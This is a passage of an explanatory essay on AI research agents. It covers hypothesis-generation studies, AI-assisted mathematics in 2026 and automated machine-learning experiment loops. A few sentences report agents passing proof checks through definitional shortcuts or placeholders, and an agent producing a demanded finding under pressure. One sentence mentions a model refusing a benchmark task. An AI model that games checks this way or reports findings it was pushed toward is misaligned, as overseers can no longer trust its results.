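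Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared models with people. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the puzzle each addressed. Twenty-six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, then proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. The team asked each paper's authors to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

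Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and they proposed much the same hypotheses as one another. Five were reasoning models (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1), which work through a problem at length before answering. Their hypotheses were more varied, but the data do not show whether they were more or less varied than the human authors' hypotheses.

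Human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, such as that a treatment has no effect, and every model, including two that search the web, did so even less often. In the abstract, Bao and colleagues make the stronger claim that no model proposes them spontaneously. They attribute this to the shortage of negative results in the literature that models learn from. If research agents also rarely propose null hypotheses, they produce most of their null results while looking for something else.

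In the ratings, an extra point for probability raised a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, while an extra point for novelty raised it by 0.12. Scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A panel with these preferences could easily overlook a breakthrough, whether a person or an AI system proposed it.

### When people carry out the ideas

Those scientists rated ideas that nobody had tried. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings stayed accurate after the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each an idea about prompting language models, without revealing its source. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher carried out the assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote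 a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing who or what had written the ideas.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were tested and lower on every measure afterward. Their scores clearly dropped more, but the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant if each idea counts once. Part of the drop came from feasibility, because six AI ideas called for expert or native-speaker judges, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusion. The larger cause was that the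 first reviewers had often assumed the method would work, while the later reviewers could see whether it did.

Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting beforehand tended to end up among the less exciting. This is reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas, including the 25,139 that Bao and colleagues collected. The experiment tested only ideas about prompting and used a 2024 model, so the size of the drop in scores may not apply to other fields or newer systems.

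### Predicting which ideas will work

An agent with mostly poor ideas could still do well if it had research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines taste as picking the direction whose advantage appears only in later work.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five current models. The team had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, ran the changes, and asked each model to predict the new score. The best predictor, Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 per cent of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes. The team estimates that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would capture about 70 per cent of the gain from the best one available. However,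 half the ideas were meant to make the score worse, and choosing among ideas that are all meant to improve it is probably harder.

All five models predicted smaller changes than occurred. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Bansal and colleagues call this a systematic error, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who could explain only half of the variation would have predicted about 1. Either way, exceptional ideas look more ordinary before testing than after, which is a problem for any agent that uses predictions to find breakthroughs.

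Records of past experiments greatly improve the predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untried changes in five machine-learning settings. The average correlation with the true ranking was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with them. In one setting the team tried 13 models, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

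*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste in designing experiments for a problem that has already been chosen. A model or a human expert designs the experiments, and the same coding agent runs both sets, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The benchmark has eight machine-learning tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. On the other seven, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

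Jaffe and Sherburn then had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. They combined known components in 72 per cent of their submissions, followed an existing recipe in 20 per cent and altered a known component in 8 per cent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the result doesn't show that people are more inventive than models.

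The tasks also had a clear score. When the team hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Models do much worse at predicting results in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) tested them on 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. They were right about 20 per cent of the time, whether or not they rated the outcome as predictable. Human experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they rated as unpredictable and about 80 per cent on those they rated as predictable. Unlike the models, experts can therefore tell which experiments are safe to skip.

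*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI forecasts of discoveries made after a model's training data ended. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 54 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. It was 56 per cent with search limited to earlier pages and 78 per cent with unlimited search.

A model's choice of research problem is harder to score. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose the next step for an existing line of research, and in many cases they consistently preferred directions other than the one the original researchers recommended. Only later work could show whether those preferences reflect poor taste or better taste than the researchers'.

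### Training taste and searching for surprise

Developers can train models to judge ideas better. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' ratings. The biology version picked whichever of two hypotheses the scientist had called more novel 69 per cent of the time. Peer reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time. Ready-made models that scored each idea separately did no better than chance on novelty. Three general-purpose models that compared the two ideas were right 53, 55 and 61 per cent of the time, though their answers changed with the wording of the question. The training therefore helped, but by less than the comparison with chance suggests.

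*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations instead of ratings to train a model to judge papers. The model also worked on papers from later years and from fields outside its training, and a second model trained with it proposed ideas that were judged to have higher impact. Both approaches teach a model what scientists value now. Breakthroughs sometimes change what scientists value, and Bao and colleagues concede that such changes are harder to learn.

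Another approach avoids human taste altogether. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that receives a data set but no question, and searches for results that contradict its own expectations. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the data and proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it.
2. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are yes. The system adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so that a few answers cannot produce certainty, and the initial belief is 9/12, or 75 per cent.
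3. Other agents write the analysis code, run it and check that it tests the hypothesis.
4. The system asks the model ten more times, now showing it the result, and adds these answers to the earlier ones. If all ten are no, belief falls to 9/22, or 41 per cent.
5. Belief has crossed 50 per cent, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise and scores 1. If three of the ten new answers had been yes, belief would have been 12/22, or 55 per cent, and the score would have been 0.
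6. The system chooses an earlier hypothesis to build on, and repeats the process until it has tested 500.

Because each new hypothesis builds on an earlier one, the hypotheses form a tree. At each fork, the system follows the branch with the highest value of

surprises / visits + C × √(2 × ln(visits to the parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours branches the system has rarely visited, and C sets the balance between them.

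On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, the method found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other ways of searching. People with advanced science or engineering degrees agreed that 67 per cent of the ones they checked were surprising. When the search instead rewarded results that GPT-4o directly called surprising, the figure was only 11 per cent. Asking a model for its expectations before and after a test evidently predicts what will surprise people much better than asking it whether a result is surprising.

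The surprises more often turned belief into disbelief than the reverse. A failed prediction can therefore itself be the discovery, a role for failure that the four premises leave out. Models rarely propose null hypotheses, but a system can still arrive at them by testing claims it predicts are true and noting which ones fail.

A surprising result isn't necessarily true or important, however. It may come from chance or a faulty analysis, although reviewers who checked 175 experiments on one data set found about 98 per cent of them sound. It may also be surprising only because the model lacks relevant knowledge. People found the results of this search no more interesting or useful than those of searches that rewarded other qualities.

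### A lasting limit or a habit

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI ideas are narrow because of how models are trained. Models learn from a literature that leaves out failures, and developers then train them to give answers that human raters like, which favours the consensus. They say that adding agents to criticise and rank the ideas only reorders what the model already produces. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can correct a system within seconds. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because they didn't compare the same models before and after the training they blame.

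They give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. Colleagues were hostile for years, but Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. They suggest that a model trained on the textbooks of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern. That is plausible, but Shechtman started with a measurement and took the surprising result seriously; he didn't need a brilliant hypothesis. AutoDiscovery also rewards surprise. Some breakthroughs may therefore need only an ordinary idea and a careful reading of the result.

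Other evidence suggests that much of the narrowness depends on the model and the prompt. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 ideas with ten downloadable models. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6 to 18 per cent less varied than ideas written without any papers. When the team pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five ways of choosing the papers made the ideas 10 to 18 per cent more varied. The 2026 versions of four model families also produced slightly more varied ideas on average than the 2025 versions when working without papers, but their ideas scored lower for quality.

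*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that pooling product ideas from several models made them almost as varied as people's ideas. Bisht and colleagues gained much less from pooling, perhaps because extending a given paper leaves less room for variety than inventing a product. Current models also differ widely in how varied their ideas are. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents doing financial research, ideas proposed in the same round had average correlations of 0.31 and 0.37 for two GPT models, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for two other models. Runs with less similar ideas tended to score higher.

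The lack of variety looks more like a default tendency than a lasting limit, though even the leading models in Bisht and colleagues' experiment still show it. The evidence on quality is older, since the ideas that people carried out came from a 2024 model and most of the ideas that scientists rated came from models that developers have since replaced several times.

None of these experiments measured the importance of the ideas directly. To do that, researchers would have to give current models and human experts the same open question, carry out all the ideas, and wait to see which ones changed the field. Si and colleagues completed the first two steps, but with a model that is now old. The third step would take years in most sciences, but in mathematics a proof can settle a famous question as soon as someone has checked it.

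## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that a process that mostly fails can yield breakthroughs. In January 2026, AI attempts on a well-known list of open problems succeeded only once or twice in a hundred tries. By the end of November, AI systems had disproved two old conjectures and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The failed attempts did little harm because computers can check whether a proof is correct.

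### Why a failed proof does little harm

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written as computer code. Most of the results below rely on one called Lean. Its core, a small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic from the axioms or earlier steps. The kernel could have bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

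In a large experimental search, false positives from chance or from a fault shared across experiments can make the few real successes hard to find. A sound proof checker brings both kinds of error close to zero, so a thousand wrong proofs waste only the computing time needed to write and check them.

A rejected proof is also less misleading than a null result. It shows that one argument has a gap, but the theorem may still be true and parts of the argument may be sound. Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found this in October 2025, when he wanted to prove that the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the minimum of a function always settles on the right answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs, but the steps before each error included correct partial results. Ryu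 checked the steps himself and fed the sound ones back to the model, and within days he had answered a question that had been open for 42 years.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that lets Lean accept a result without proof. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, which exposes the placeholder but not the shortcut. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. The risk is smaller for a famous problem, whose formal statement experts may already have agreed on, than for a question an agent made up.

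### From AlphaEvolve to the Erdős problems

In January 2025, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao of UCLA, began testing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. A language model writes programs that each build a candidate, such as an arrangement of points. The system scores the candidates and repeatedly alters the higher-scoring programs. By late May the team had tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8.

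This is close to pure search, with an automatic score in place of a proof checker. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another of the four, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two, even in areas where the team had no expertise.

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but that their results are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody can calculate a success rate without counting the failures. A fixed list of problems makes that count possible. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, has compiled one on a website, with more than 1,200 of the thousands of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed before his death in 1996.

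In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a new database of AI attempts at these problems. The success rate was 1 to 2 per cent, and the successes were mostly on easier problems. A team led by Google DeepMind published a larger screening the same month:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems screened | 700 |
| Candidate solutions flagged | 212 |
| Candidates graded | 200 |
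| Correct | 63 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |
| New | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the graded candidates were wrong, as expected from a search of this kind before a reliable check. The last two rows show that nine of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature, which a proof checker can't detect because it checks only the logic. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had run into the same problem on Christmas morning, when he posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in 1977.

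In May a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5 per cent) at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost that much, each solution cost on the order of $10,000. These results support premise 3, that cheap trials will turn up rare successes, but most of the successes were minor.

### Search and ideas in the results of 2026

Erdős's unit distance problem is an important one that asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero once n is large enough. Most mathematicians believed him, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

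The model's new idea was to use existing tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The unit distance result therefore qualifies as a breakthrough.

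The Jacobian conjecture fell in July. It concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a polynomial map can reverse the original everywhere. Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample in three variables:

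F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Anyone can check this with pen and paper. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it with Isabelle, another proof assistant.

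In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao explained why brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. The Jacobian determinant of a typical degree-seven map in three variables has about 1,300 terms that would all have to vanish, but the map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total.

Mathematicians later found a structure that explains the apparent coincidence. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same product. Under a suitable condition on the pairs, a small change to one pair cannot produce another with the same product, so the multiplication is reversible near any given pair, but not overall. A three-dimensional slice of this map gives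 the counterexample.

Tao's count rules out a blind search through the coefficients. A search through structured constructions of this sort would have been much more promising, but Tao doesn't report how many of these Fable tried. The model also didn't work entirely alone. Ramos and colleagues note that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who announced the map, credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

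In August, Anthropic described an attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis in which failures are easier to count. The zeros of the zeta function (the points where its value is 0) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for this purpose lie on a single vertical line. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

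Sumner told Claude to try again. Over a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical tests and reviewed one another's work. Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

The proof combines several mathematicians' recent work with a paper from 2000. Claude built a quadratic form, a rule that assigns a number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line make the form positive in some directions, and zeros off the line make it negative in others. Claude treated both together and used an inequality that needs only two totals. The simplest inequality of this kind, which holds when the sum is positive, is

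number of positive values ≥ (sum of values)² / (sum of squared values)

For the values 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 4 and the squares add up to 14. The bound is 16/14, or about 1.14, so someone who knew only the two totals could conclude that at least two of the values are positive.

Of the cases on record, this one is closest to the argument for "yes". A system failed 650 times, continued, and produced an important result that Lean has checked. But in its account, Anthropic credits a deeper second attempt and Sumner's encouragement, and does not trace any part of the proof to the failed ideas. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of persistence than for premise 2, that failures show where to look next.

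In September, OpenAI had about ten thousand agents work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The agents proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and ten million dollars for the run. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed an approach for rougher forces, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had just extended it to smooth forces for related equations. OpenAI denies that it drew on Alpöge and Buckmaster's work.

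### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Five weeks earlier, Tao had suggested that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050.

A person chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers, using a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers themselves. Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to the part of Alpöge's note reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a sum over the primes up to X needs a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million needs a chain of a thousand. He gives this as one of tens of such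 contributions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and mathematicians certified it in a day. ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves the exact version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's shared library. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

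According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge said on X that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles" and that much of it might be unnecessary. That much clutter only makes a checked proof longer, whereas in an experiment it would be a reason to doubt the result.

It is unclear how original the proof is. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many familiar ideas, while the new proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. An expert had steered the machine towards a promising approach, so the result is not an example of a machine trying ideas until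 one works.

### A swarm of agents in applied fields

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University wanted to know what agents would do with less guidance. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field or topic, a folder of papers, computing tools and one standing instruction to make real, correct, useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents were to verify their work by proof or computation where possible.

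The runs covered optimisation, thermodynamics, the transport of heat and matter, the kinetics of aggregation, and catalysis. Within weeks, the agents had produced many research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs. The pair had spent months building tools that kept people closely involved, and they write that the simpler procedure achieved more in a day than those tools ever had. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest models available at the time, produced most of the output.

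Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and Lean has confirmed some of the results. They expect a full review to take months and don't claim that everything is correct or new, so the study gives no hit rate. Its claim is also more modest than those above, since much of the output appears incremental. The study adds evidence that agents can choose their own questions in theoretical fields outside pure mathematics and get results worth reviewing.

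### Whether solved problems add understanding

Tao has given a reason not to judge progress by the number of problems solved. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If so, an AI that solves problems indiscriminately could use up the best ones while adding little understanding. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, far more than anyone could absorb quickly.

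In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as a benchmark. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what the proof is. Claude agents also took eleven days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which Buzzard holds a five-year grant. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result reveals nothing about mathematics.

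The best reply is what people have done with AI results. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine read Claude's August paper on the zeta function for a couple of hours and then gave up. He went to the earlier articles it drew on and noticed that an extra constraint on the equations made much of the complicated mathematics unnecessary. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that this gave him a simpler proof of the same percentage, further facts about the zeros, and ideas he hopes to use elsewhere. Maynard called the new argument conceptually clearer. He also thought Claude's original proof contained new ideas, which interested him more than the percentage.

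AlphaEvolve produced a similar case in October 2025. A group of mathematicians asked it for pairs of permutations with a large value of a certain measure of complexity. When the number of items was a power of two, its program shrank from about 50 lines to five, and the mathematicians could read it. They found that the permutations between each pair formed a high-dimensional cube, a structure they had not asked about. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians, said that it had been in front of them for 50 years.

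Even an unreadable proof can be useful. Much of number theory and some results in computing assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's method also proves. Those results no longer depend on an assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Tao's point is a good argument against treating 706 solved problems as 706 advances. It is a weaker argument that AI cannot produce breakthroughs, though people had to turn the output into understanding in the cases of Lamzouri and the cubes.

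### What carries over to other fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". *Understanding AI*, however, raises the possibility that this ability will not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

Some of this progress should extend beyond mathematics. The unit distance and zeta results both depended on seeing that work in one area could solve a problem in another, and that skill doesn't require a proof checker. Theoretical physics and chemistry also contain claims that agents can prove or compute, as in the Purdue runs.

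Failed attempts are harder to make harmless in a laboratory than in mathematics. A laboratory can test whether a compound kills a bacterium, but each test uses materials and time and can give a false positive or a false negative. An agent therefore cannot make thousands of bad attempts and rely on tests to discard them all.

This also affects how hard people can safely push an agent. Sumner's messages to Claude were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and the AlphaEvolve team also found that encouragement seemed to help. Barreto and a friend got more out of GPT-5.2 by presenting the open problems as easier than they were. These tricks are fairly safe in mathematics because the kernel rejects a false proof however confident the agent is. In data analysis, which has no kernel to check the result, the same pressure could produce a false discovery. Fa and Culjak's agent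 found a link between vitamin D and depression after they told it to find one.

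## Machine-learning research with a score to improve

A program can often score a machine-learning result within minutes, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. A scored task is a research task in which a fixed metric of this kind measures success automatically. Scores are less trustworthy than the proof checkers that machine learning lacks, because they vary by chance and an agent can sometimes raise them without improving anything. They still let an agent discard most of its bad ideas without a person's help.

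### Keep or discard

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program called autoresearch. It gives a coding agent one graphics processor (GPU) and the script that trains a small language model, taken from his project nanochat. VentureBeat describes the loop:

1. The agent reads the script and thinks of a change, such as a different learning rate.
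2. It edits the script and trains the model, typically for five minutes.
3. It measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the old script. Then it starts again.

In one overnight run the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score by 2.8 per cent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. An early progress chart, described in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows that the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. Karpathy then left the agent to tune a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped, or 3 per cent. The 20 changes also worked on larger models, and together they cut the time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

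*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) presents the 700 experiments as a glimpse of where AI is heading. The agent's changes were modest. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that the biggest gain in one long session came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also added a layer and adjusted how the model represents word positions. It noticed that one set of the model's weights lacked regularisation, a standard safeguard against overfitting. Skilled people had missed this omission while maintaining the code for months.

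A rule that keeps every improvement also keeps some lucky runs. An agent that tried 700 changes with no effect would still keep about six of them, by the rule for new records in "What more trials buy". Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, estimate that the score of an unchanged script varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. At that level of variation, the luckiest of 700 runs would beat the average by only about 0.002. The overnight run gained 0.028, so luck may explain a few of the kept changes but very little of the gain.

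The five-minute limit is a more serious problem. A smaller batch helps partly because it allows more updates in five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had sped up nanochat's full-length training by raising the batch size to a million tokens. A short test can therefore favour changes that may not help in longer runs, so the check on larger models is important.

The same loop works on ordinary software. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that a benchmarking script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on. He adds that the work he describes would have been impossible without thorough existing tests.

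### From 5,000 ideas to 21 advances

DeepScientist, whose hit rate of 0.4 per cent was quoted in the first section, looks for new methods instead of better settings. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the system three problems and a strong published method for each. A language model scored every new idea for its usefulness, its quality and how much the system would learn by trying it. The system tested the ideas with the highest weighted totals and wrote up those that beat the published method.

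| Problem | Ideas | Tested | Advances | Hit rate among tested ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting text written by AI | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Finding which agent made a team of agents fail | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Making a language model produce text faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |

The month-long search used about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 950 per advance. The gains were uneven. Accuracy at finding the faulty agent rose from 17 to 47 per cent on one version of the test, but text generation became only 1.9 per cent faster.

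The choice of what to test mattered. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas on each of three problems, almost none succeeded. At the hit rates in the table, those 300 tests should have produced about eight advances. This supports the earlier point that ranking ideas can help more than testing a larger number of them.

Three experts examined 300 of the failed trials and found that about 60 per cent had ended early because of coding errors. Most of the rest brought no improvement or made things worse. The trials that ended early gave no evidence about whether the ideas worked, so some of the system's apparent dead ends were probably not dead ends.

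In a separate one-week test, the system found one advance with 4 GPUs and eleven with 16. Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the memory that the parallel searches shared, but they didn't run the same test without it. Chance could also account for part of the difference, because the counts are so small.

None of the advances is clearly a breakthrough. Three reviewers recruited by the team praised the ideas but gave the system's five papers an average score of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for all submissions to ICLR 2025.

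Success was also rare when another team tested a different agent. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but left the data, the scoring code and the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to beat the older methods, and did so in 1 of 15 runs. That run also beat the published solution on average, although it was well ahead on one of the two measures and behind on the other.

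In an extra set of runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method, but it still failed to beat the older methods. In one case the agent understood the idea, but its code never generated any of the data the method depended on. The models date from 2025 and each run had a budget of $10 to $20, so current agents would probably do much better.

### A team that records its dead ends

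Gao and colleagues built AutoScientists at Harvard to run the same kind of search with a team of agents. Three analyst agents propose experiments and six other agents run them, with no agent in charge. All of them can read a log of every experiment and a registry of dead ends. The registry records what a team tried, how the score changed and why the team rejected the idea. An analyst that revisits a rejected range of settings has to explain what is different this time.

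The system also guards against lucky runs. The team keeps any change that improves the score by more than two standard deviations. If the improvement is smaller, an agent retrains the model from a different random starting point, and the team keeps the change only if both runs beat the old score. Gao and colleagues point out that one false improvement does lasting damage, because every later experiment builds on it.

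On Karpathy's task, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a score that autoresearch reached in 65 with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second comparison is more informative about premise 2, that failures show where to look. Both systems started with the same list of dead ends and the best script AutoScientists had found in 50 experiments. AutoScientists kept 7 of its next 93 changes and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, while autoresearch kept none of its 100 changes.

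One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting score, but the difference is still much larger than the noise. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. The team's first success came from reordering two steps in the model's attention mechanism, a change the single agent never proposed. Both had the same record of failures, so that record doesn't explain the team's advantage, which most likely came from a wider range of ideas.

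AutoScientists used more tokens in this comparison because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the amount of reasoning. Karpathy's own single agent started from almost the same score and got down to 0.9697 in 126 experiments, lower than AutoScientists after about 143. The setups may have differed, but the discrepancy is a reason not to put too much weight on either result.

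To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | Predicting heart toxicity (higher is better) | Cell communication (higher) | Drug binding in blood plasma (higher) | Language-model training (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No comments on each other's work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
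| Fixed teams and directions | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
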